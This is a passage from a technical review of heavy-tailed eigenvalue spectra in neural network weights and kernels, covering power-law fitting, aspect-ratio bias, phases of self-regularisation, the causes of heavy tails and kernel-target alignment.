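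A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the eigenvalue follows a bell curve, is harder to rule out. On logarithmic axes its density is a parabola, and a short piece of a wide parabola looks straight. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values above a cutoff of 15 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential. All three samples looked roughly straight, and their test could not reject a power law for any.

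With their log-normal, more data helps only slowly. The Hill estimator gives an α of about 2.0 for all values above 15 and about 2.5 for those above 150, so the tail does curve. But only 8% of the values lie above 150. A sample of 100 has about eight of them, and the standard error of the higher estimate is about 0.5. With 400 values the standard error is still about 0.26, and the difference between the two estimates is less than two standard errors. Weight spectra are harder still, because their tails often span much less than a factor of ten.

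Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the comparison on 345 layers from five published models: ResNet34, a vision transformer, GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. They used a likelihood-ratio test to determine which of two fitted distributions makes the observed eigenvalues more probable, and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

| Alternative to the power law | Power law fits better | Alternative fits better | Inconclusive |
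|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |

For most layers, the data did not distinguish a power law even from an exponential, which has no heavy tail. Pooling the eigenvalues of 100 small digit classifiers gave 51,200 per hidden layer, and the log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law in every layer.

Martin and Mahoney had reported the opposite in 2018, finding that a power law or a truncated power law always fitted best among the distributions they tried on fully connected layers of published image classifiers. The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a fitted α is safer as a summary of how slowly the spectrum falls off than as evidence that the eigenvalues follow a power law.

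### What to report beside α

The distance D is the usual measure of fit, but it means little without k, the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Even when the power law is correct, D is typically somewhat below 1/√k, so a D of 0.05 is unremarkable for 100 eigenvalues but far too large for 4,000. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore scale their threshold for D by 1/√k in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, which matters when the size of the tail changes between checkpoints. Their other test compares the power law only with an exponential. A log-normal can also fit better than an exponential, so passing that test does not establish a power law.

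A p-value combines D and k in one figure. Clauset and colleagues compute it by simulation:

1. Fit the cutoff and α to the real data and record D.
2. Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it.
3. Fit each artificial set from scratch, including its own cutoff, and record its D.
4. Take the share of artificial sets whose D exceeds the real one.

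They reject the power law if this share, the p-value, is 0.1 or less. A high p-value supports the power law here, but only weakly when k is small. As with fits to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the p-value tends to be too high because eigenvalues are not independent. A report of α should also include the p-value, D, k and the result of a likelihood-ratio test against a log-normal.

### How the shape of a matrix changes α

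Two layers can have different values of α just because their matrices have different shapes. In the usual scaling, the eigenvalues of a square noise matrix extend from 0 to 4, while those of a 512-by-100 noise matrix extend only from 0.31 to 2.08. The narrower spectrum looks lighter-tailed. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies a Hill estimate, computed from the top half of the eigenvalues, of about 2.1 for the square matrix and 3.8 for the 512-by-100 one.

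*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this misleads people in practice. An image classifier for CIFAR-100's 100 categories often ends in a 512-by-100 matrix. In trained ResNet-34 and VGG-16 networks, α for this layer was larger than is typical of well-trained layers. Methods that treat a large α as a sign of undertraining would therefore flag the layer because of its shape.

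The problem also arises with non-Gaussian noise. Martin and Mahoney simulated matrices with heavy-tailed entries, and for moderately heavy tails the relation between the entries' exponent and the fitted α depended strongly on matrix size.

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called FARMS, for Fixed-Aspect-Ratio Matrix Subsampling:

1. Slide a window of fixed shape, normally square, across the weight matrix to obtain several submatrices, which may overlap.
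2. Compute the eigenvalues of each submatrix.
3. Merge the lists, which is equivalent to averaging the spectra.
4. Apply the Hill estimator to the merged list.

For the 512-by-100 layer, the method uses nine 100-by-100 windows, which give 900 eigenvalues instead of 100. Because the windows overlap, these eigenvalues contain much less information than 900 independent values would, and the standard-error formula would underestimate the uncertainty. In a convolutional layer, the method treats each position in the filter as a separate matrix.

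On untrained ResNet-34 and VGG-19 networks, the older method gave some layers a much larger α than others, and the last layer's α rose with the network's width. With FARMS, α was nearly the same in every layer and did not change with width, as expected for pure noise.

The correction makes weak signals harder to see. Hu and colleagues correctly argue that a learned direction normally extends over the whole matrix, so every window contains part of it, but that part is weaker. In a 512-by-100 matrix of unit-variance noise, a single direction needs a singular value of about 15 to produce a spike. A 100-by-100 window has a lower threshold, about 10, but the direction's singular value there is only 44% as large, so it must be about 23 in the full matrix to produce a spike in the window. A direction with a singular value between 15 and 23 is therefore visible in the full spectrum but not in the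 windows.

### Testing the correction

In the most direct test, Hu and colleagues trained the first layer of two-layer networks of various widths on labels from a known teacher, which depended on one hidden direction, and measured how well the weights aligned with that direction. Across these networks, the correlation between α and alignment was −0.89 when α was estimated with FARMS and −0.51 when it was estimated from the whole matrix. Better alignment went with a smaller α, as they expected. However, both α and alignment change with width, so width may explain part of the correlation.

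Most of the other tests used α in an existing method and measured whether the method improved. AlphaPruning sets how many weights to delete from each layer of a language model, with more deleted from layers with lighter tails. Hu and colleagues replaced its α with their own and measured perplexity, which expresses the uncertainty in the model's predictions as a rough number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better.

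| Model | Weights deleted | Pruning method | Perplexity, whole-matrix α | Perplexity, FARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 70% | magnitude | 2,029 | 414 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70% | SparseGPT | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 80% | SparseGPT | 96.0 | 79.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 85% | SparseGPT | 401 | 411 |

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The most striking result is the fall in perplexity from 2,029 to 414, but a model with a perplexity of 414 is still useless for most purposes, and its average accuracy on seven question-answering tasks rose only from 38.2% to 38.9%. Where pruning had damaged the model less, the gain was small. FARMS gave lower perplexity in most settings, but not all.

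The LLaMA-7B figure of 79.4 is also the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows. The average over all 16 is about 87, still better than 96.0. With 500-by-500 windows the gain almost disappeared in three of the four settings, although these windows correct for shape just as well as larger ones. The window therefore needs to be large enough to preserve the layer's structure, as well as having a fixed shape.

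A pruning gain shows that the new α ranks the layers better for pruning. It doesn't show that α measures how well a layer has trained, or that the tail is a power law. The ranking could work because α reflects some other property that makes a layer easy to prune, such as how evenly its weight is spread over directions. Separating these explanations would require comparing α with simpler rankings, such as by stable rank or matrix shape alone.

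Hu and colleagues tested the shape correction more specifically in an experiment on learning rates. TempBalance gives layers with lighter tails a higher learning rate, and its users normally exclude layers with extreme shapes. When those layers were included, the accuracy of a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.2% to 73.2%. With FARMS and all layers, it was 74.3%. The correction made the exclusion unnecessary but barely improved on the best earlier result. When the method set the learning rates for fine-tuning on a fluid-dynamics task, the error fell by 5.7%.

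### A reporting procedure

Anyone who publishes a tail exponent can make it checkable by reporting five things:

1. The estimator and the software, including whether the fit was a plain or a truncated power law.
2. The cutoff and the rule that chose it, with the values of α that result from keeping half as many and twice as many eigenvalues.
3. The number of eigenvalues above the cutoff, with the standard error and the measures of fit. Below about 50 eigenvalues, it is better to show the spectrum and give no α.
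4. The shape of the matrix, including how a convolutional layer was flattened and the size of any windows.
5. A shuffled control: the range of α that the same procedure gives for shuffled copies of the matrix. If a trained square layer has an α of 2.1 under the top-half rule and its shuffled copies do too, the estimate contains no evidence of learning.

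## Finding what produced a heavy tail

If the shuffled copies of a matrix have the same heavy tail as the original, the individual weights are heavy-tailed, as in the networks that Wang and colleagues initialised with Cauchy-distributed weights. If only the original has the tail, training has arranged the weights in a non-random way. Large steps, noise from small batches, the optimiser, and the structure of the task can all cause this. The cause matters because the best-known theory of heavy tails treats them as a sign of good training.

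### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

That theory comes from Martin and Mahoney, who call it heavy-tailed self-regularisation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting the noise in its training data, such as a penalty on large weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that training regularises a network even when nobody adds such a penalty, and that the weight spectrum shows how strongly. They write each weight matrix as W = W_rand + Δ, where W_rand is noise and Δ is what the layer has learned, and they sort spectra by how Δ compares with the noise:

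| Phase | Spectrum | Learned part Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | fits the Marchenko–Pastur law | too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | a shelf of eigenvalues just above the noise edge | just strong enough to cross the edge |
| Bulk+spikes | a random bulk with isolated eigenvalues far beyond it | strong, in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | a bulk that fits poorly and trails off | many correlated directions |
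| Heavy-tailed | no visible edge, and a power law fits better than a random bulk | larger than the noise |
| Rank collapse | many eigenvalues at zero | over-regularised |

The MP soft rank falls from 1 in the random-like phase to about 0 in the heavy-tailed one. Rank collapse, the "+1" in "5+1", is a pathological state that Martin and Mahoney produced only with an extreme penalty on the weights. Bleeding-out and bulk-decay are easy to confuse because both have extra eigenvalues just above the bulk edge. Martin and Mahoney distinguish them by the shape of the histogram there, which is concave in bleeding-out and convex in bulk-decay.

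The phases also describe finished networks. When Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier from the 1990s, one layer ended with a random bulk up to about 3.5 and spikes from 5 to about 25. In AlexNet, they found no acceptable Marchenko–Pastur fit for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, and a power-law fit gave α = 2.25. They argue that LeNet5's noise edge separates signal from noise, much as a conventional penalty suppresses weak directions and keeps strong ones, while AlexNet has no such boundary because its learned correlations have every size. They speculate that all large, well-optimised networks have heavy-tailed weight spectra.

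Martin and Mahoney's evidence for a typical range of α comes from 106 fully connected layers in published image and language models. More than 80% had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6. People who use the theory often take an α between 2 and 4 as a sign of a well-trained layer. However, the survey included only finished models that someone had thought worth publishing, so it can't show that badly trained layers fall outside the range. Two layers of Inception, an accurate image classifier, had values of 5.26 and 4.48. Martin and Mahoney suggest that Inception may not be fully optimised, but this is hard to test without an independent measure of optimisation.

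### Moving one layer through the phases with batch size

Martin and Mahoney's strongest experiment changes only the batch size. They trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, without explicit regularisation. The batch size ranged from 500 down to 2, and they combined ten runs at each size to smooth the histograms. The first fully connected layer, a 4,096-by-384 matrix, went through all five main phases:

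| Batch size | Spectrum of the first fully connected layer |
|---|---|
| 250 and above | random-like |
| 100 | bleeding-out |
| 32 | bulk+spikes |
| below 32 | increasingly bulk-decay |
| 2 | consistent with heavy-tailed |

The much smaller second fully connected layer showed four of the five. Test accuracy generally rose as the batch size decreased. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data, and that this explains why networks trained with large batches tend to do worse on new data, which is known as the generalisation gap.

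The experiment shows that batch size can change the phase, but it doesn't show how. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data takes 100 steps with a batch size of 500 and 25,000 steps with a batch size of 2. At a fixed learning rate, the small-batch network therefore takes far more steps, and its steps are noisier. Training accuracy was also lower at batch sizes above about 100, so the random-like spectra may be partly due to incomplete training.

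*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* largely answers the objection about unfinished learning. It reports a similar experiment in which the training loss fell below 0.01 at every batch size, and the spectra still ranged from random-like to heavy-tailed. The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of noise.

Settings other than batch size can also move a layer between phases. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, moved the spikes to much larger eigenvalues and shrank the bulk. A penalty on the squared weights had a similar effect.

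### Large steps without gradient noise

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed sampling noise by computing every step from all the training examples. They used the network and the one-direction teacher from Wang and colleagues' four runs, trained only W, and then refitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples.

After a single step, plain gradient descent produced a spike at a learning rate of 2,000, while Adam needed about 0.1. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step, that estimate comes from a single gradient, so the division leaves only the sign. With Adam's usual settings and no bias correction, every weight moves up or down by 3.16η, where η is the learning rate, however small its gradient.

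The BBP threshold gives a rough check on both numbers:

1. For this 1,500-by-1,000 layer, an update needs a singular value of about 35 to produce a spike.
2. The first gradient is close to a single outer product, and the signs of an outer product form another outer product. Adam's first step therefore concentrates on one direction. Kothapalli and colleagues prove that its largest singular value grows like √(hd), and in their simulations it was about 2.62η√(hd), or 3,200η here.
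3. Adam's threshold is then η ≈ 0.011. This fits the experiments, in which a rate of 0.01 gave no spike after one step and a rate of 0.1 did.
4. The plain gradient is tiny because of the network's scaling. Its largest singular value is roughly 0.02, so the threshold is in the region of 2,000.

A learning rate therefore means nothing without the optimiser and the scaling of the network.

With more steps, the spike turned into a heavy tail. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 2,000 got there within 10 steps. For Adam, the time depended strongly on the learning rate:

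| Adam learning rate | When the spectrum was heavy-tailed |
|---|---|
| 1 | after 10 steps |
| 0.1 | after 10,000 steps |
| 0.01 | not after 10,000 steps, but after 1,000,000 |

Step size matters here for more than how far the weights can move. A hundred steps at 0.1 could move a weight as far as ten steps at 1, but the hundred smaller steps did not produce the tail.

At a learning rate of 0.2, Kothapalli and colleagues observed the intermediate stages. A spike appeared after one step, the bulk started to decay by step 5, and a heavy tail began to form by step 50. They describe this as the spike diffusing into the bulk. To track it, they measured the squared overlap between the singular vectors of the weights and those of the latest update. The top vectors nearly coincided after one step, but the overlap had spread over many vectors after ten. In one gradient-descent run, the largest eigenvalue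 fell roughly tenfold between steps 5 and 6 as the leading direction turned away from the update that had produced it.

The teacher in these experiments has a single hidden direction, so the number of directions in a heavy tail need not match the number of features in the task. This weakens the case for interpreting a tail as many learned features of different strengths.

The tail also formed early in larger networks. Kothapalli and colleagues trained the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 on three datasets, using full-batch Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Several layers had heavy-tailed spectra after ten steps, so a heavy tail is poor evidence that a layer has finished training.

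### When α between 2 and 2.5 went with good predictions

Kothapalli and colleagues also compared α with test error, using 8,000 examples, ten steps and learning rates from 0.001 to 3,000. For Adam at rates between 0.01 and 1, the Hill estimate of α was between about 2 and 2.5, and test error was lower when α was lower. At rates above 100, α fell below 1.8 and the error was higher. They conclude that heavy but not extreme tails are favourable.

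The favourable range begins close to the α of pure noise. If the Hill estimator uses the top half of the eigenvalues, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies an α of about 2.45 for an untrained 1,500-by-1,000 matrix. A value of 2.4 in this layer is therefore no sign of learning, and the informative quantity is how far α has fallen from its starting value. The range also can't confirm Martin and Mahoney's range of 2 to 4, because they chose the cutoff by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which gives very different values of α on the same noise.

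Several results limit what α can reveal even in this small network:

- At Adam rates between 1 and 100, the Hill estimate stayed in a similar range although the predictions got worse and a distant spike had distorted the spectrum.
- When Kothapalli and colleagues used tanh for both teacher and student, the favourable range of learning rates shrank, and an α of about 2, which had gone with good predictions before, now went with poor ones.
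- Raising the standard deviation of the label noise from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the error, but the spectra looked the same.

The last result is the strongest evidence against judging a layer from its eigenvalues alone. In that comparison, the overlaps between the singular vectors of the weights and those of the update did change.

### Noise that multiplies the weights

A different explanation blames the randomness of small batches. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, study how SGD behaves when the learning rate stays constant for a long time. The simplest case is linear regression with one weight w, where a step on the example (x, y) is

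w ← (1 − γx²)w + γxy,

with γ the learning rate. The term γxy adds noise to the weight. The factor 1 − γx² multiplies the weight by a random number, and this multiplicative noise can produce a power law even if the data themselves have light tails.

Suppose that each step halves the weight with probability 3/4 and doubles it with probability 1/4, and then adds a little noise. On average the logarithm of the weight falls, so the weight doesn't run off to infinity. But a run of doublings occasionally makes it very large. By a classical result on such recursions, the probability that the weight exceeds t falls like t^(−μ), where μ solves

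E|A|^μ = 1,

with A the random factor and E the average. Here the equation is (3/4)2^(−μ) + (1/4)2^μ = 1. It gives 2^μ = 3, so μ ≈ 1.58. At this value the weight has infinite variance, although no single step ever more than doubles it, apart from the added noise.

In regression, the factor 1 − γx² that multiplies the weight at each step exceeds one in size whenever γx² is above 2, where γ is the learning rate and x is the input. Hodgkinson and Mahoney prove that if the inputs can take any value, as Gaussian inputs can, the long-run distribution of the weights is heavy-tailed at any learning rate for which that distribution exists. A larger learning rate makes the factor vary more, and a larger batch makes it vary less by averaging x² over more examples. Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend the argument to momentum, Adam and other optimisers, under conditions on how strongly a step can stretch or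 shrink the distance between two sets of weights.

The dependence on batch size is in the same direction as in Martin and Mahoney's experiment. However, the mechanism concerns the sizes of individual weights, while the heavy tail is in the eigenvalues. If the entries are independent, the two are connected by the relation α = 1 + μ/2, which Martin and Mahoney give for very large matrices with μ below 4. Entries with μ = 1.58 would then give a spectrum with α ≈ 1.79.

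Trained networks generally don't fit this pattern. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* notes that the spectra of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed while their entries are not, and that the multiplicative mechanism seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. Kothapalli and colleagues also show that a tail can form without sampling noise. Multiplicative noise is therefore a possible explanation if the tail survives shuffling, but an unlikely one if it doesn't. Batch noise could still help arrange the weights without making their sizes heavy-tailed, but this theory doesn't cover that case.

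### A tail copied from the target

In the experiments so far, the task was fixed and the training settings produced the tail. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, consider a network whose tail comes from the task. Its neurons square their inputs, and its output weights are fixed, so its output depends on W only through WᵀW:

f(x) = Tr[S(xxᵀ − I)]/√d, with S = WᵀW/√(pd),

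where p is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs, I the identity matrix and Tr the sum of the diagonal entries. Here the spectrum of W is no longer a side effect of learning. Together with its eigenvectors, it is the learned function. The teacher has the same form, with a matrix S\* in place of S.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The sum of the squared weights is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, so adding one unit to any eigenvalue, large or small, raises the penalty by the same amount. Suppose a is the estimate from the data of a number s that can't be negative. Minimising (s − a)²/2 + cs gives s = a − c when a exceeds c, and zero otherwise. Statisticians call this soft thresholding.

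Defilippis and colleagues derive the same rule for the whole spectrum:

1. Take the target matrix S\*.
2. Add δZ, where Z is a symmetric matrix of pure noise whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2. The number δ grows with the label noise and shrinks as the data become plentiful.
3. Shift every eigenvalue to the left by an amount c, which reflects the penalty.
4. Set all negative eigenvalues to zero.

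The BBP threshold applies at the second step. A target eigenvalue s above δ produces a spike at s + δ²/s − c, while a smaller one disappears into the noise. Three settings applied to the same target eigenvalues show the range of results:

| Target eigenvalue | Noisy data, weak penalty (δ = 1, c = 0) | Noisy data, strong penalty (δ = 1, c = 2) | Plentiful data (δ = 0.05, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
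| 8 | 8.13 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | hidden in the bulk | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | hidden in the bulk | 0 | 0.51 |
| Noise bulk | 0 to 2 | none | 0 to 0.1 |

Noisy data and a weak penalty produce a bulk with spikes. A strong penalty removes the bulk and the weaker features, leaving spikes and zeros. With plentiful data, the learned spectrum nearly matches the target's, so it has a heavy tail only if the target does.

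In this setting the target itself has a heavy-tailed spectrum, with its i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−γ) for some γ above 1/2. The number of eigenvalues above x is then proportional to x^(−1/γ), and differentiating gives a density with tail exponent α = 1 + 1/γ, which is 2 when γ = 1. With a weak penalty, the full tail appears only when the number of examples n is far larger than d^(2γ+1), because the noise has to shrink below the smallest target eigenvalue. For d = 100 and γ = 1, that means well over a million examples to estimate a symmetric matrix with 5,050 independent entries. With less data, the same task produces a bulk with spikes.

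This account also relates the spectrum to the error. The second moment of the bulk measures the noise the network has learned, the spikes are features it found, and the hidden target eigenvalues are features it missed. With a weak penalty, a spectrum with a bulk and spikes occurs both while the test error is falling and while it is rising, so the phase alone does not show which is happening. When the error is rising, additional data reveal more spikes and narrow the bulk, but the bulk's total power grows as the network starts to fit label noise.

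Defilippis and colleagues trained networks with up to 800 inputs, and the histograms and errors agreed with the formulas. The equations behind their argument are proven only for n proportional to d², so wider use relies on this numerical agreement. The formulas describe the weights that minimise the penalised loss, whichever path training takes to reach them. By contrast, the tails that Kothapalli and colleagues found after ten steps depend on the path. A heavy tail that appears early in training with large steps probably comes from the path, while one that persists at the minimum for any step size is more likely to reflect the target.

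Inputs whose variance is uneven across directions can also produce a heavy tail. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* shows that a power law in the data can pass directly to a network's features. It also argues that the data can't be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same data end up with different tail exponents.

### Heavy tails without heavy-tailed entries

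To explain tails in matrices whose entries look ordinary, *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* changes how strongly eigenvalues repel one another. It describes N eigenvalues by a joint probability density proportional to

Πᵢ e^(−V(λᵢ)) · Π_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N).

The function V keeps the eigenvalues within a plausible range, and the second product makes it unlikely that two of them lie close together. In an ordinary random matrix with real entries, the power in that product is 1. In this model, the power is κ/N, where κ stays fixed as the matrix grows, so this repulsion between any two eigenvalues becomes very weak. The result is the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The name comes from physics, where repulsion between particles has little effect on their motion at high temperature.

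Strong repulsion spreads the eigenvalues evenly and gives the bulk its sharp edge. Without repulsion, each eigenvalue is an independent draw from a gamma distribution, whose density is a power law with an exponential cut-off. The parameter κ moves the spectrum between these extremes. The model approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law as κ grows without limit, and the tail becomes heavier as κ falls towards zero.

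A small κ indicates that a matrix has structured eigenvectors. For example, a kernel over 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 rows. Its best-fitting κ is 1,000 if it is an arbitrary symmetric matrix, about 10 if its eigenvectors factor into one part for the inputs and one for the outputs, and zero if it is diagonal. On this view, a heavy tail appears because the architecture and training restrict which eigenvectors the matrix can have, and no single weight has to be unusually large.

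When the model was fitted to the small AlexNet at different batch sizes, an infinite κ described the three spectra with the lightest tails, and values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 described the others. Modeling the spikes required a separate term for structure in the data. The fits show that one family of curves can describe all five phases, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause, since κ was fitted to the same histograms it was meant to explain.

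The gaps between eigenvalues provide an independent test of the model, and the results are evidence against reading it literally. For κ = 5.5 and 384 eigenvalues, the repulsion power would be about 0.014, so the eigenvalues should be spaced almost as if they were independent. In the spacing tests described earlier, Thamm and colleagues instead found gaps close to those of an ordinary random matrix in every layer, including layers of AlexNet and VGG with heavy-tailed spectra. The model approximates a more complicated distribution, and may fit the histogram while getting the gaps wrong. In that case, κ doesn't measure how strongly the eigenvalues in a trained layer repel one another.

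### How the update rule shapes the tail

The optimiser affects the rank of each weight update. The first update is nearly rank one under both plain gradient descent and Adam. Later gradients are sums of several outer products, and Adam usually raises their rank substantially by rescaling each entry separately. This is a plausible reason why both Wang and colleagues and Liu got heavy tails more readily from Adam than from gradient descent. But gradient descent also produced a heavy tail at a learning rate of 2,000, so a heavy tail alone doesn't show that Adam was used.

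Muon, an optimiser that several developers of large language models have adopted, replaces all the singular values of an update with approximately the same number and keeps the singular vectors. In a 1,500-by-1,000 layer, an update that spreads its squared length equally over 1,000 directions is about 32 times weaker along its leading direction than a rank-one update with the same total squared length. One would therefore expect Muon to delay isolated spikes and let many directions grow together.

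This doesn't determine the shape of the final spectrum. Updates that keep the same direction from step to step add up in proportion to the number of steps, while updates in random directions add up only in proportion to its square root. Consistent features could therefore still stand out after enough steps. Anyone comparing a Muon run with an Adam run should measure each spectrum against its own baseline, and not apply a range of α derived from one optimiser to the other.

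### Separating the causes

Most of these explanations predict the effect of changing one setting, so an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one setting at a time. Before retraining, the experimenter should shuffle the entries of the matrix. If the tail survives, the next step is to check the initial weights and try a run with a larger batch or a lower learning rate, which should weaken multiplicative noise. If the tail disappears, the comparisons below are more useful.

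| Change | Hold fixed | Result that implicates this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, to a half and a tenth | optimiser, batch, data, initial weights | the tail weakens and does not return with longer training |
| Batch size, up to the full dataset | learning rate and number of steps | the tail weakens or disappears |
| Optimiser | data, initial weights, distance travelled by the weights | the tail differs although the distance is the same |
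| Target, by shuffling the labels or changing the teacher | inputs and all training settings | the tail disappears, or its exponent follows the target's |
| Initial weights, by a new seed, scale or distribution | everything else | the tail differs by more than it does between seeds |

Three of these comparisons are easy to get wrong.

**Batch size.** Experimenters usually fix the number of epochs, so changing the batch size also changes the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, matching the steps of a 100-epoch run with a batch of 32 takes about 1,600 epochs with a batch of 500. If that takes too much compute, they can shorten the small-batch run instead. Comparing runs with matched steps isolates the effect of the noise, and also comparing runs with matched epochs shows how much the extra steps contribute.

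**Optimiser.** Different optimisers can take steps of different sizes at the same learning rate, as the thresholds of 2,000 and 0.1 show. It is better to tune each optimiser until the change W − W₀ has the same length, and to report the training loss as well, because two runs with changes of the same length can still fit the data to different degrees.

Training on shuffled labels tests whether the target produced the tail, because it keeps the inputs and the optimiser the same but removes any relation between the inputs and the labels. If the tail survives, the task's structure did not produce it, and the most likely causes are large optimiser steps or the inputs. The network may need longer to fit random labels, so one should compare the spectra both after the same number of steps and at the same training loss.

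Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point can miss a cause that needs two factors together. Adam gave heavy tails only at high enough learning rates, so an experimenter who started from Adam at a low rate and varied only the batch size would not find the cause. Comparing learning rates under each optimiser avoids this problem. Two optimisers, three learning rates and three random seeds make 18 runs, which is manageable for a small network but not for a large language model. The practical substitute is a smaller model with the same architecture, data and optimiser. The result carries over only if the smaller model's spectra change in the same way as the large one's at the checkpoints available for both.

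## Reading the spectra of kernels

Unlike the spectrum of a weight matrix, the spectra of the conjugate kernel (CK) and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) depend on the inputs used to compute them. But they also give more information about learning.

### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

In the lazy regime with the squared loss, the part of the training error along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt) in suitable units of time. Suppose two examples have labels 1 and −1, and the kernel K has ones on the diagonal and a number c in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + c, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − c. If the network's outputs start at zero, its error lies entirely along (1, −1).

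| c | Eigenvalues | Eigenvalue along the labels | Time to remove 90% of the error | Alignment with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.99 |
| +0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 0.11 |

With c = −0.8, a step that raises the output on the first example lowers it on the second, so both outputs move toward their labels. With c = +0.8, the same step raises the second output too, moving it away from its label, and training takes nine times as long. The two kernels have the same eigenvalues, so nobody could tell from those alone which network will learn faster.

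On real data, eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to be coarse patterns that vary slowly from one input to the next, while those with small eigenvalues capture fine detail. Networks therefore fit broad structure first, a tendency known as spectral bias. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) use it in *Spectral Reach* to explain how learning moves through the spectrum. For a lazy network, how the target is distributed over the eigenvectors also determines how well the network predicts new data, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* explains.

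### Kernel–target alignment

The last column of the table is the kernel–target alignment,

yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

where y is the vector of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Let aₖ be the share of the labels' squared length that lies along the k-th eigenvector, so that the shares add up to one. The alignment is then

Σₖ λₖaₖ / √(Σₖ λₖ²).

For the first kernel in the table, the alignment is 1.8/√(1.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.99. It reaches 1 only when K is a multiple of yyᵀ, which means that the network treats all examples with the same label as identical.

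A large average value across the kernel's entries can make this measure misleadingly low. In the wide ReLU layer from earlier, the constant part adds an eigenvalue of about 320 to the CK on 2,000 probe inputs. Suppose that the labels are balanced and lie entirely along another eigenvector with eigenvalue 40, and that the other eigenvalues are all 0.3. The alignment is then only 0.12, although the layer separates the classes very well. Centred alignment first subtracts the mean from every feature, which removes the constant part, and gives 0.95 in this example.

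*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) compared centred and uncentred alignment with the accuracy that kernels achieved. The uncentred version was negatively correlated with accuracy on one classification task, while the centred version correlated well on every dataset. *The Confidence Score* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to the mean and a hybrid measure that adds alignment at a local scale. Many papers on neural networks still report the uncentred version, so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

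### Kernels of real networks in training

Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes and compared the NTK spectrum before and after training:

| Optimiser | NTK spectrum after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | unchanged | 79% |
| SGD | heavier tail | 84% |
| Adam | heavier tail still | 86.4% |

No new spikes appeared, because the untrained network already had spikes on these images. The ordering is the same as in the synthetic experiments, but three runs with different optimisers can't show that the change in the kernel caused the gain.

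They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset as positive or negative. They could not compute the NTK of such a large model, so they tracked the CK, which had a heavy tail and several spikes before fine-tuning began. Its largest eigenvalue first fell and then rose, while the first eigenvector became more aligned with the training labels. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic reading, that the model unlearns old features and acquires new ones within a few epochs. The rise in alignment supports the claim that it acquires new features. The fall in the eigenvalue is weaker evidence of unlearning, since the top eigenvalue of an uncentred CK may mostly reflect the size of the average activation. The model ended with 95.9% accuracy on its training tweets and 84% on new ones, so an alignment computed from training labels probably overstates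 how well its features work on new tweets.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how the learning rate affects alignment during training at the edge of stability. In this regime, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives) rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then oscillates around that value. With squared loss, the top NTK eigenvalue behaves in nearly the same way.

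A four-layer network was trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes at different learning rates, from the same starting weights and to roughly the same training loss. Larger learning rates gave a final NTK with higher alignment, and more of the labels lay along its leading eigenvectors. The alignment rose fastest while the sharpness was falling. It gained between 0.003 and 0.007 per step in three such periods, and changed by 0.0003 and −0.0014 per step in the two periods of rising sharpness between them. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. In a two-layer linear network, larger learning rates shifted the labels towards the leading eigenvectors without much change in the normalised eigenvalues, as with the two kernels in the first table.

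The linear network also shows why falling sharpness and rising alignment go together. After a short initial phase, the NTK on the training inputs X (one input per column) is approximately

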